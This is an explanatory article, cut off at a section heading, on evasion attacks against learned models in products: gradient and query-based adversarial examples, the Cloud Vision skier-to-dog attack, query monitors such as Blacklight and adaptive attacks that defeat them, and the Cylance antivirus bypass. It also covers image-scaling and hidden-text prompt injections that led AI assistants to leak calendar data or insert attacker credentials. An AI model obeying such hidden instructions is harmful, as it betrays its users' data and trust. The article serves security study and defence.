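# Attacks on the Learned Models inside Commercial Products

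## How a learned feature is attacked at prediction time

Many commercial products contain a feature that relies on a learned model. A mail provider, for example, trains its spam filter on examples rather than writing a rule for every kind of spam. It gathers messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs mostly match those labels. The provider then runs the trained model on unlabelled mail. Antivirus scanners, speed-limit readers in cars, face checks at banks and assistants that summarise mail work in a similar way, although the assistants use far larger models. Prediction time is the stage at which the trained model is used on new inputs.

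In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input at prediction time so that the trained model gives the output the attacker wants. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Spammers did this by hand before researchers had a name for it. They disguised the words that filters looked for, or padded an advertisement with words from ordinary correspondence.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the first demonstrations of these attacks against spam filters to 2004. The subject grew large only after 2013, when two groups independently found a general way to compute inputs that mislead a model. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that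 people could hardly see a difference, and an image-recognition network then labelled a set of them "ostrich". The other group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), evaded detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that they posted later. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning posted between 2021 and July 2024.

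### The path of one message

Suppose someone sends an advertisement for counterfeit watches to a customer of the mail provider. The provider's server receives the message with its headers, text, links and attachments (capture). Software then decodes it, strips the formatting and turns the rest into a list of numbers called features, such as the number of links or how often each of several thousand words occurs (preprocessing). The model maps that list to a score. A decision rule compares the score with a threshold and might, for example, classify any message that scores above zero as spam. The provider then delivers the message, files it as junk, rejects it or holds it back (response).

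An outsider's influence differs a good deal from step to step.

| Step | What an outsider can write | What an outsider can read |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Nearly the whole message | Whether the server accepted it |
| Preprocessing | Nothing directly, but the choice of format and encoding affects which features come out | Nothing, unless the code is public |
| Model | Nothing directly, only the features to which the message gives rise | The score, if the product displays one; the parameters, if the vendor ships the model to customers |
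| Decision rule | Nothing | The label, and after many trials roughly where the threshold lies |
| Response | Feedback such as a "not spam" click, with an account on the service | The folder a test message lands in, a bounce, or silence |

The attacker does almost all the writing in the first row and reaches everything further down through it. The steps around the model are therefore part of the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can influence what a product takes in or learn from what it gives out. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a paper by university researchers and practitioners from security and internet companies, stresses that the model is one component of a larger system. Some inputs never reach the model. For example, an intrusion detector may divert traffic with a known signature to a branch that has no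 model. The paper also cites an attack on image scaling, a routine preprocessing step, in which the scaled picture showed something different from the original. The model labelled the scaled picture correctly, but the system still got the attacker's original picture wrong.

The click in the last row may also affect later training. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, divides an AI system into a training environment and an operation environment, and data from operation flow back into later rounds of training. A message that is an input today may therefore be a training example next month. Evasion works only through the input and leaves the trained model unchanged, whereas poisoning corrupts the training data or the parameters so that the model itself is wrong. Model theft extracts a copy of the model, or details about it,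 and doesn't require a wrong verdict. An ordinary software flaw, such as a bug in the code that opens attachments, would exist even if the product had no learned model.

NIST's terms are similar. Vassilev and colleagues class evasion as an integrity violation at the deployment stage, list model theft under privacy compromises as "model extraction", and leave conventional attacks on the hosting platform to conventional security taxonomies. They give generative models a separate branch, which includes indirect prompt injection, where a language model follows instructions placed in content it reads for its user. Kiribuchi and colleagues find the scheme hard to use in practice because it sorts attacks by the attacker's objective as well as by method, so one method can appear several times. Model poisoning has three identifiers. Evasion has two, one general and one for attackers who can only query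 the model, and the Japanese guide merges these two.

### What the attacker has to find

Write $f$ for the trained model together with its decision rule, $x$ for the original input and $t$ for the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for an input

$$x' \in A(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') = t,$$

where $A(x)$ is the allowed set, all the versions of $x$ that would still serve the attacker's purpose and that the attacker can actually produce. An attack with a particular $t$ in mind is a targeted attack. If any mistake will do, the condition becomes $f(x') \neq y$, with $y$ the correct label, and the attack is untargeted. For a filter with only two labels the two conditions are the same.

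In their formal definition, Apruzzese and colleagues also require that the model classified $x$ correctly and that the true label of $x'$ is still $y$. Without the second requirement, a spammer who replaced an advertisement with a birthday greeting would count as having evaded the filter.

The two papers of 2013 solved different versions of the problem. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the output and looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces it:

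$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=t, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m,$$

where the last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values in its legal range. Biggio and colleagues fixed the size of the change and pushed the score as low as it would go:

$$\min_{x'} g(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x',x) \leq d_{\max}.$$

Here $g$ is the score, positive for malicious inputs, and $d$ measures how far the attacker has moved. Their reason was that an input that only just crosses the threshold stops working as soon as the vendor adjusts the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker aims well past it. This is the more useful formulation for attacks on products.

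Both versions need a rule for what may change. In research on images, the usual rule has been a small pixel budget, under which no pixel's value may change by more than some $\epsilon$. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this rule seldom matches a real attacker's situation. They set out five possible rules. The pixel budget is a proxy for the strictest, which allows only changes that no human could detect by comparison with the original.

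A looser rule requires only that the attacker preserve the content. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated copyright matcher, but the viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate cropping, a thick border or a re-filmed television screen. A third rule requires only that the input look or sound like something real. A voice assistant might obey a command hidden in an innocuous-sounding advertisement, and the person in the room has no original recording to compare it with. Under the fourth rule, the input must carry a payload of some kind. For example, malware must still run, and spam must deliver an advertisement, though any advertisement will do. The fifth rule allows any input, and the voice attack comes close to this case if nobody is home to hear it.

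Biggio and colleagues express such rules mathematically. For spam, the distance $d$ can count the words changed, since a message with too many substitutions no longer works as an advertisement. For PDF malware, the attacker can add content but cannot safely remove it, so a feature that counts objects in the file can only increase.

The small budget is useful for measuring a model's errors. A change too small to see cannot change the right answer, so nobody can dispute that a flipped label is an error. But the budget describes attackers poorly, because they rarely need their input to resemble an original that the victim has never seen. Apruzzese and colleagues add that in malware detection, no human looks at the inputs.

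### Many small changes add up

Why do such inputs exist at all, even under the strictest rule? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from the simplest kind of model, one that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$g(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b.$$

Let the attacker shift every feature by the same small amount $\epsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every shift then pushes the score the same way, and the total movement is

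$$\epsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|) = \epsilon m n,$$

with $m$ the average absolute weight and $n$ the number of features. Take 1,000 features, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and a shift of 0.01 per feature. The absolute weights sum to 100, so the score moves by 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. A spammer reverses all the directions to bring the score down, and an input that stood 0.8 above the threshold ends up 0.2 below it.

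On average, each feature contributed one thousandth of that movement. To get the same effect by changing only one feature of average weight, the attacker would have to shift it by 10, a thousand times as far. With 2,000 similar features, the score would move by 2.0, with no feature changing by more than 0.01. Each feature needs to change less as the number of features grows, and a photograph has hundreds of thousands of them.

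The effect of the attack depends on the direction of each push. If every weight has a magnitude of exactly 0.1 and the attacker picks the directions by tossing a coin, the pushes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.03. Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same contrast in handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the model still labeled about half of them correctly. Distortions of around 0.06, computed against the model under test, reduced its accuracy to zero. A vendor who tests a feature with random noise therefore learns very little about how well it will resist an attack.

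The example fits pixels better than mail, because an attacker can make a pixel one per cent brighter but cannot make a word occur one per cent more often. Biggio and colleagues therefore search the neighbouring inputs that can exist for the one that most reduces the quantity the attacker is minimising. In a spam filter, this means making fewer, larger changes to the features whose weights reduce that quantity most.

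Neural networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because designers choose components that behave in nearly linear ways so that training goes smoothly. The weight of each feature then gives way to the gradient, which tells how fast the output changes when that feature changes, starting from this particular input. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the cost that training tries to reduce, a number that is large when a model with parameters $\theta$ does badly on input $x$ with correct label $y$. The fast gradient sign step is

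$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Training uses the gradient to change the model's parameters so that the loss falls. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient to find whether slightly increasing or decreasing each pixel's value would raise the loss. The attacker then changes every pixel once, by $\epsilon$, in the direction that raises it. Backpropagation, which training already uses, computes the gradient in a single pass, so the attack takes very little computation.

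For a linear classifier, the step is exactly the worst case within the budget. One such model, which told handwritten threes from sevens, had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on attacked ones. For neural networks, the step only approximates the worst case, but a network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on all ten digits still got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong. Its average confidence on them was 97.6%, so discarding low-confidence predictions would not have protected a product. The budget in these tests was 0.25, a quarter of the full range from black to white. Changes of that size are clearly visible, although people can still read the digits. On a photograph, a budget of 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of the time.

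Later methods mostly repeat the step. Projected gradient descent, which Vassilev and colleagues list among the notable attacks, takes many small steps and returns to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leads outside the allowed set. Biggio and colleagues had used much the same loop. Because the single step takes little computation, it also made it practical for developers to train models on attacked inputs, which is called adversarial training.

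Researchers do not yet know whether near-linearity fully explains adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had pictured them as rare pockets in the input space that random sampling almost never hits. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possibility, that models rely on features which predict the label well but do not match what people perceive. Theoretical work on the question continues with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which covers a family of networks common in image recognition. An attacker can use the step without knowing the explanation, because it needs only a gradient.

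### Knowledge, access and surrogates

However, the attacker needs the model to compute that gradient exactly. Whether this is realistic depends on the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. The watch seller's goal is to get the message into the inbox. The seller may know the training data, the list of features, the type of model, its parameters, or only the verdicts on past messages. The seller can change the message's text and links but not the provider's servers. The seller's strategy can range from guessing at synonyms to solving the minimisation problem above.

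Gilmer and colleagues also consider who moves first. If the attacker settles on a method and the defender then sees samples of it, the defender can train on those samples and has a great advantage. If the attacker can study the finished defence and compute new inputs against it, the defender has no fixed pattern to learn.

An attacker with white-box access has the model itself, including its parameters, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Researchers often assume white-box access because it shows how a system fares against the worst possible adversary, but they do not use the terms consistently. Apruzzese and colleagues found that one paper uses "white-box" for an attacker who knows the model but not its training data, while another calls an attacker with the same knowledge "gray-box". They propose instead stating, for each component of the system,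 whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero. For example, an attacker who has a mail filter's parameters but does not know how it turns mail into features has only limited knowledge of the filter.

An attacker with only black-box access has two main ways to get a gradient. The attacker can estimate it from many queries to the product, or compute it on a surrogate model built or obtained to stand in for the product's own.

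Biggio and colleagues describe an attack that uses a surrogate model. The attacker collects mail of the sort the filter handles. If the filter gives verdicts, the attacker submits this mail and records them, because the surrogate should copy the filter's behaviour, including its mistakes. The attacker then trains the surrogate on this data, computes an adversarial example using full access to the surrogate's gradient, and sends that example to the real filter, a step known as a transfer attack.

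A surrogate is only reliable where it has seen data. Gradient descent may wander into a region with no real mail in it, where the surrogate's low score means little. To prevent this, Biggio and colleagues minimise

$$\hat g(x') - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x'-x_i}{h}\right)$$

within the same distance limit. The first term is the surrogate's score. In the second, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are legitimate messages that the attacker has collected, and the function $k$ is large when $x'$ lies close to one of them, with $h$ setting how close counts as close. The weight $\lambda$ decides how much this resemblance matters. The attack then drifts towards messages that look like ordinary mail, at the price of more changes to the original.

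An input computed to fool one model will not necessarily fool another, and the first measurements were mixed. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and tested them on a network with two hidden layers of 100. The second network misclassified 20.3% of them. When they made the digits for the second network instead, the first misclassified 6.6%. Somewhat larger random noise fooled neither network, so the adversarial changes did transfer, but at rates too low for an attacker to rely on.

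Three years later, reported success rates were much higher. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack on a neural network hosted by the company MetaMind. The attack used only the labels that the network returned, and the network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), label queries for 800 inputs were enough to build surrogates for classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the attacked inputs, respectively. The surrogate could be a different kind of model from the target. The earlier rates were probably lower partly because Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that works, and an input that barely fools one model is less likely to fool another. The later targets were also easy to reach because they returned labels for the researchers' queries.

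### Open, closed and invisible systems

The terms white-box and black-box describe an attacker's access to a model. Apruzzese and colleagues propose also classifying the whole system by how users relate to it. An open system, such as the driver-assistance program OpenPilot or the language model GPT-2, has public source code. A closed system has proprietary code and components, but users can submit inputs and see the outputs, either freely, as with Google Translate, or subject to a fee or query limit, as with the image-recognition service Clarifai. An invisible system operates out of sight, so the people it judges may not know whether, when or why it acted, and any feedback they get may arrive late or reflect the work of another system.

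Surrogate attacks trained on the target's verdicts suit closed systems, but they have too little data to learn from when the system is invisible. A spammer who gets no reply, for example, can't tell whether the message went to the junk folder or the recipient wasn't interested. Published experiments tend to use easier conditions. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues collected from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems.

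The category depends on the attacker's access as well as on the product. A spam filter is invisible to a sender who knows only the recipient's address. If the sender opens an account with the same provider, mails test messages to it and checks which folder they land in, the filter becomes close to a closed system. However, each test yields only one label, which may come from a rule about the sender's address rather than from the model.

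## Cloud image recognition: attacks through the query interface

Google Cloud Vision is a paid service that labels pictures. A customer's software uploads a photograph and receives a short list of labels, such as "skiing" or "snow", each with a confidence score. The model stays on Google's servers, so customers have only black-box access, and Google does not publish a full list of the labels. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives a price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries and a limit of 1,800 queries a minute per user.

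An attacker can therefore send many queries for little money. Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom, Anish Athalye and Jessy Lin used this to make the service label a photograph of skiers as a dog. They first described the attack in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017). A revised paper, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), extended it to services that return no scores.

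### A gradient from score differences

Without the model's parameters, the attacker has to estimate the gradient of the "dog" score from the scores. One slow method is to raise and lower a single pixel value, compare the two scores, and repeat for every value in the picture. Ilyas and colleagues ran their laboratory tests on Inception V3, an image-recognition network that takes pictures with 299 × 299 pixels and three colour values per pixel. Estimating one gradient this way would take 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries, and an attack needs many gradients.

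Ilyas and colleagues changed all the pixels at once. They added random noise to one copy of the picture, subtracted the same noise from another, and submitted both. With $F$ for the score of the target label, $x$ for the current picture and $u_1,\dots,u_m$ for $m$ random noise patterns, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\;u_i ,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Each fraction measures how steeply the score rises in the direction $u_i$. Multiplying by $u_i$ credits that rise to the pixels in proportion to how far the noise moved them.

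A picture with two pixels shows why this works. Suppose the score rises by 3 per unit of the first pixel and falls by 1 per unit of the second, so the true gradient is (3, −1). The noise pattern (1, 1) gives a slope of 3 − 1 = 2 and contributes (2, 2). The pattern (1, −1) gives a slope of 3 + 1 = 4 and contributes (4, −4). Their average is (3, −1). With either pattern alone, the estimate for each pixel includes an error from the other pixel's effect, but the errors from the two patterns have opposite signs and cancel. With random noise they cancel only on average, so the estimate gets better as $m$ grows.

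In practice a small $m$ was enough. The researchers used 50 noisy copies per estimate, which gave 25 directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions. Random directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular, so the queries rarely measure the same thing twice. The attack then takes a standard projected gradient step, using only the sign of the estimate for each pixel, and repeats the process from the new picture. It reached a randomly chosen target label for 99.2% of 1,000 test pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries, and changed no pixel value by more than 5% of its range.

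### From a dog to a group of skiers

This attack needs a score for the target label, but Cloud Vision returns scores only for the labels it ranks highest. For the skiing photograph, "dog" was not among them, and small changes to the picture would not have added it, so the attacker would have had no score differences to use.

Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with a photograph of a dog, which the service gives a "dog" score. The attack gradually turns this picture into the photograph of the skiers while keeping "dog" on the list of returned labels. It alternates between two operations. The first moves every pixel as close to its value in the skiing photograph as it can while "dog" stays on the list. The second uses the estimated gradient to raise the "dog" score, so that the pixels can move closer again. If no step of a reasonable size keeps "dog" on the list, the attack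 slightly loosens its limit on how far pixels may differ from the skiing photograph, then tightens it more gradually. It stops when every pixel is within the chosen budget of the skiing photograph and "dog" is the top label.

The scores that Cloud Vision returns don't add up to one and don't seem to be probabilities. This did not matter, because the estimator works with any score that rises as the picture gets closer to being classified as a dog.

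The finished picture looked like the skiers, but Cloud Vision labelled it "Dog" with a score of 91% and "Dog Like Mammal" with 87%, followed by "Snow" and "Arctic". No pixel value differed from the original by more than a tenth of its range, which was twice the limit used in the laboratory tests. In a second, untargeted attack, the researchers took a photograph of a rifle and lowered the highest score among all gun-related labels until none of them appeared. LabSix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), a short account by the same group, offered the skiing pictures for download so that readers could try them on Google's public demo.

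Neither version of the paper gives the number of queries for Cloud Vision or records a response from Google. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimated that the targeted example took about 170 gradient steps and 20,000 queries, which would cost about $30 at the 2019 price. One example per attack is enough to show that the method worked on the December 2017 service, but not to estimate a success rate.

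### What a shorter answer costs the attacker

A provider could return less information with each query. Ilyas and colleagues measured how this affects attacks on Inception V3 by hiding more and more of the model's output. The last two columns of the table below apply Cloud Vision's 2019 price and rate limit to their query counts.

| What the service returns | Attacks that succeed | Median queries | Price | Time |
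|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $17 | 6 minutes |
| The top label with its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $74 | 28 minutes |
| The top label alone | 90% | 2.7 million | $4,050 | 25 hours |

Hiding all but one score made the attack take about four times as many queries. Hiding that score too multiplied the number of queries by another 54, mostly because of how the attack replaces the missing score. It submits many slightly noisy copies of the current picture and counts how many still get the target label. If 40 of 50 copies come back as "dog", the picture is well inside the region the model labels "dog", and the attack uses 0.8 as its score. Each score therefore takes 50 queries instead of one.

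Later attacks that use only labels need far fewer queries. HopSkipJump searches between a picture of the target class and the original until it finds the point where the label flips. It then uses the labels of noisy copies around that point to estimate the tilt of the boundary between the two labels, so each label gives it more information. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran several attacks on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. HopSkipJump needed a median of 12,625 queries, compared with 10,213 for the score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two attacks measure the size of a change differently, but a provider that hides its scores today should still expect to raise the attacker's bill by much less than the table suggests.

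An attacker who wants to avoid queries altogether can try a transfer attack. Ilyas and colleagues cite one on Clarifai, in which researchers computed pictures against several ImageNet models at once and sent the service only the finished pictures. Just 18% of the targeted examples produced the intended label. The much higher transfer rates for Google and Amazon in the previous section came from an easier task. The Google service in that experiment, its Prediction API, let customers train a classifier on their own small dataset, and any wrong label counted as success. An 18% success rate is poor for an attacker with a single picture that has to work, but it might be enough for one who has a hundred pictures and needs only a few to succeed.

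Many real attackers of image services have even looser requirements. Websites use cloud detectors to block violent or pornographic uploads, and an uploader trying to evade them only needs viewers to recognise the picture. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, tested such detectors from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. Ordinary image processing, such as adding noise, removing the colour or changing the brightness, got past every detector they tried, with a reported success rate of 100%. Their three more elaborate attacks, which used a few thousand queries, succeeded between 8% and 100% of the time, depending on the service and the subject. The researchers stayed within the services' free quotas. They reported the weaknesses to the five companies and describe the replies as "very active and positive acknowledgements", but name no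 specific fix.

### Watching for near-identical pictures

Query attackers send thousands of nearly identical pictures, which few ordinary customers do. Chen and colleagues proposed detecting attacks by looking for this pattern instead of judging each picture by itself.

Their monitor keeps a history of each account's queries. A neural network turns every picture into a short list of numbers. It is trained to give similar lists to pictures that look alike, even after a small rotation or brightness change. For each new query, the monitor finds the 50 most similar earlier ones and computes the average distance to them. If that distance falls below a threshold, the provider cancels the account and clears its history. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger it.

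The test used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a classifier that returned only labels. The attack of Ilyas and colleagues still succeeded every time, but it took 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections. A simpler label-only method, the Boundary Attack, took 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks averaged one detection per 51 queries, so the monitor detected the attacker almost as soon as a new account had 50 pictures in its history.

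Chen and colleagues then attacked their own defence with a method they call query blinding. The attacker alters each picture before sending it, so that the queries look unlike each other but should still get the same labels. The best version, which used a second neural network to alter the pictures, succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections, so the attacker would need 97 accounts to make one adversarial picture. An attacker who somehow knew when a detection was due could instead flush the query history by sending unrelated pictures. If the provider kept the last 10,000 queries, flushing would raise the cost of an attack from about $20 to about $1,500.

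These sums depend on accounts being hard to get. Li, Shan and colleagues assumed instead that an attacker switches to another account and continues. Under that assumption, attacks succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time, because the monitor flagged fewer than 2% of the queries and lost its record of the rest of the series with each switch.

Blacklight, a detection system, compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values coarsely to remove very small changes, then cuts the picture into thousands of short, overlapping strips. A one-way hash function combines each strip with a secret value to produce a number that nobody can use to reconstruct the strip. Blacklight keeps the 50 largest numbers as the picture's fingerprint. A small change to the picture affects few strips, so two near-copies share most of their fingerprint. Blacklight rejects a query that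 shares more than 25 numbers with any earlier one.

Blacklight first detected most attacks within two to seven queries. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack finished within 100,000 queries. An attacker could stop after each rejection and wait for the provider to clear the database, but with a daily reset the fastest attack would take 1,092 days.

### How rejections help the attacker

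Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) ended Blacklight's record with an adaptive attack, described in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. They noticed that an attacker can learn about the detector from each rejection. Their attack begins by sending noisy copies of a picture and counting the rejections. If the service rejects too many, the attack spreads the copies further apart, and if it rejects very few, the attack moves them closer together, which gives a better gradient. Once it has found a workable spread, it draws its queries from that range. A rejected query does little to hinder the attack, which discards it and draws another.

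The attack uses the same trial and error to choose the size of each step and to search for the boundary between two labels. Feng and colleagues added the method to six existing attacks and tested them against four defences, including Blacklight and the monitor of Chen and colleagues. Against the unmodified defences, the best versions raised the success rate from close to 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. The attacks kept a high success rate when the researchers tried several changes to the defences.

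Chen and colleagues had considered this leak. Under their scheme, an attacker learns something about the detector only when an account is banned, and they expected a thorough study of it to take thousands of fake accounts. Blacklight rejects queries instead of banning users, which does less harm to innocent customers but tells the attacker whether each query was detected.

The provider can catch more attacks by counting more queries as "similar", but this also raises more false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how much such a defence can detect at a given rate of false alarms. In Blacklight's own tests, lowering the required match from 25 numbers to 15 caught more attacks that used large changes, but raised the false alarm rate from about zero to 0.74%. At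 a million queries a day, that would mean wrongly rejecting 7,400 customers' pictures. The true figure may well be higher, because the test pictures came from research datasets, whereas real customers upload similar pictures, such as frames of the same video or ten shots of the same product.

Transfer attacks evade these defenses because the provider sees only the finished picture. Chen and colleagues suggested pairing their monitor with adversarial training on examples made for other models. In their test, this cut the success rate of a simple transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but it also raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%, an increase few providers would accept.

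### Shrinking a picture can change what it shows

An image recognition model usually takes pictures of a set size, so the software around it shrinks larger uploads to fit. Xiao and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can exploit how this software selects which of the original pixels affect the smaller image.

Suppose the service shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, so that each block of 16 pixels becomes one. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, picks one pixel from each block and ignores the other 15. If the ignored pixels have a brightness of 10 and the chosen one has 250, a person looking at the full picture sees a dark area with an average brightness of 25 and some fine speckle, but the shrunken picture has a brightness of 250 at that point. An attacker who controls the chosen pixel in each block therefore controls everything the model receives.

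Bilinear and bicubic scaling, the other two common methods, blend several pixels. Bicubic scaling computes each new pixel from 16 old ones but gives some much more weight than others, so changes to the heavily weighted pixels still have a large effect. The attacker can calculate the least noticeable changes to the large picture that will produce the desired small one. Software that first averages over the whole block makes this much harder.

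The image-scaling attack used to matter mainly for older vision systems with a fixed input size. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, applied it to assistants that read both pictures and text. The researchers made images that looked harmless at full size but revealed written instructions when shrunk. They report success against Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. To find out how each system scales images, they first submitted test patterns such as checkerboards and looked for characteristic distortions.

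In the main demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool such a picture, and the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The assistant didn't ask first because its connection to Zapier, a service that links applications, was set to approve every action in advance, which Trail of Bits describes as the default. Requiring confirmation would have given the user a chance to stop the theft, although the hidden text would still have reached the model. The report gives no success rates and no response from Google or Genspark.

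Trail of Bits recommends that providers stop shrinking images and limit the size of uploads, rather than look for a safer scaling method, since attacks exist for many scaling methods. If a system has to transform a picture, it should show the user exactly what the model will see, including in command-line and programming tools. Vertex AI Studio instead displayed the full-size original. Text inside a picture should also never be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit consent. The size limit removes the weakness, while a preview helps only if somebody looks at it, which is unlikely when a program submits thousands of pictures.

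Conversions other than image scaling may have similar weaknesses. The abstract of the 2025 Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* lists audio transformations and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

Attackers can also hide text in an image without relying on a conversion. In *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, Davison (2026) reports tests by the security company DeepKeep on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepKeep put nearly invisible text, such as white letters on a white background, into images in a public code repository. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a member login with administrator credentials for the attacker. DeepKeep says that all four models were susceptible to varying degrees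 and that it informed both companies. However, the article gives no success rates, and DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the problem. A preview of the model's input would have helped that developer little, because the text was just as hard to see at the size the model received.

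## Antivirus: the Cylance bypass and what followed

Older antivirus software compares files with signatures, which are patterns of code or data from known malware. The vendor has to analyse each new threat and then send every customer an update. Cylance, which BlackBerry bought in 2019, sold an alternative for company computers called CylancePROTECT. It relied mainly on a learned model that could judge files nobody had analysed, and Cylance retrained the model only about every six months. Cylance installed the model on customers' machines, whereas Google keeps the Cloud Vision model on its own servers.

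In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, announced that they could make Cylance's antivirus accept almost any known malware as harmless. They added the same harmless text to every file and left the malicious code unchanged. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes the work, and Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) includes interviews with both sides.

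### From a file to a score

The model classified a file without running it, which is called static analysis. The product first parsed the file and recorded its properties, such as the number and names of its sections, the date in its header, the functions it imports from Windows and the readable text it contains. Thousands of lines of code then compared these properties with known values, and each match raised or lowered some entries in a list of 7,000 features. The date, for example, could fall into any of 3,523 ranges, each with its own adjustments. The product also looked up every string of text in a large table and changed some of the features for each string it found.

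Three matrices then turned the features into a score:

$$s = h\big(C\,h(B\,h(Ax))\big).$$

Here $x$ is the list of 7,000 features. The matrix $A$ reduces it to 256 numbers, $B$ turns those into 256 new ones, and $C$ combines them into a single number. The function $h$ keeps each result within a fixed range. Without it, the three multiplications would be equivalent to one. This is how a small neural network ordinarily works, although the Skylight researchers, who say they are not AI experts, took it for an approximation of one. The product's log showed the score on a scale from −1,000 for the most malicious files to 1,000 for the most harmless.

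Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, told Vice that the engine looks at 4 million features. Skylight counted the features in the final list and guessed that Cylance had selected the most informative ones from a much longer list, so Permeh's figure may refer to that longer list.

A model like this bases a file's score on both malicious and benign features, so a file with enough benign features can get a good score even though every malicious part is still there.

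### Why the program has to keep working

Programs are harder to alter than photographs. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues point out in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) that changing an arbitrary byte of a program will most likely alter what it does or stop it from running.

On the other hand, the size of the change hardly matters, because nobody looks at a program's bytes. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) note in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that defences which assume a small change therefore do not fit this problem.

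The attacker also cannot easily work backwards from features to a file. A gradient might help the attacker find a combination of 7,000 feature values that would get past the model, but the attacker still has to build a working program with those values.

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) examined which features of an existing malware classifier an attacker could easily change. Many were easy to change in only one direction. A malware author can import a library function and never use it, but to remove a function that the malware needs, the author must find another way to do the same thing. Adding an unnecessary file access is just as easy, but ransomware cannot avoid reading and writing most of the files on the disk. Other features, such as the internet addresses that a program contacts, are easy to change in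 any direction.

The obvious attack is to add content to a malicious file, and the file format for Windows programs makes this easy because it permits sections that the program never uses. Researchers had exploited this against MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. They used the network's gradient to choose bytes that would push its classification towards harmless, and put them only in an unused section. When Fleshman and colleagues repeated the attack on 1,000 malicious files, 95.4% evaded detection. MalConv was a research model to which the attacker had full access. A year later, Skylight tried something similar on a commercial product.

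### What the installed product gave away

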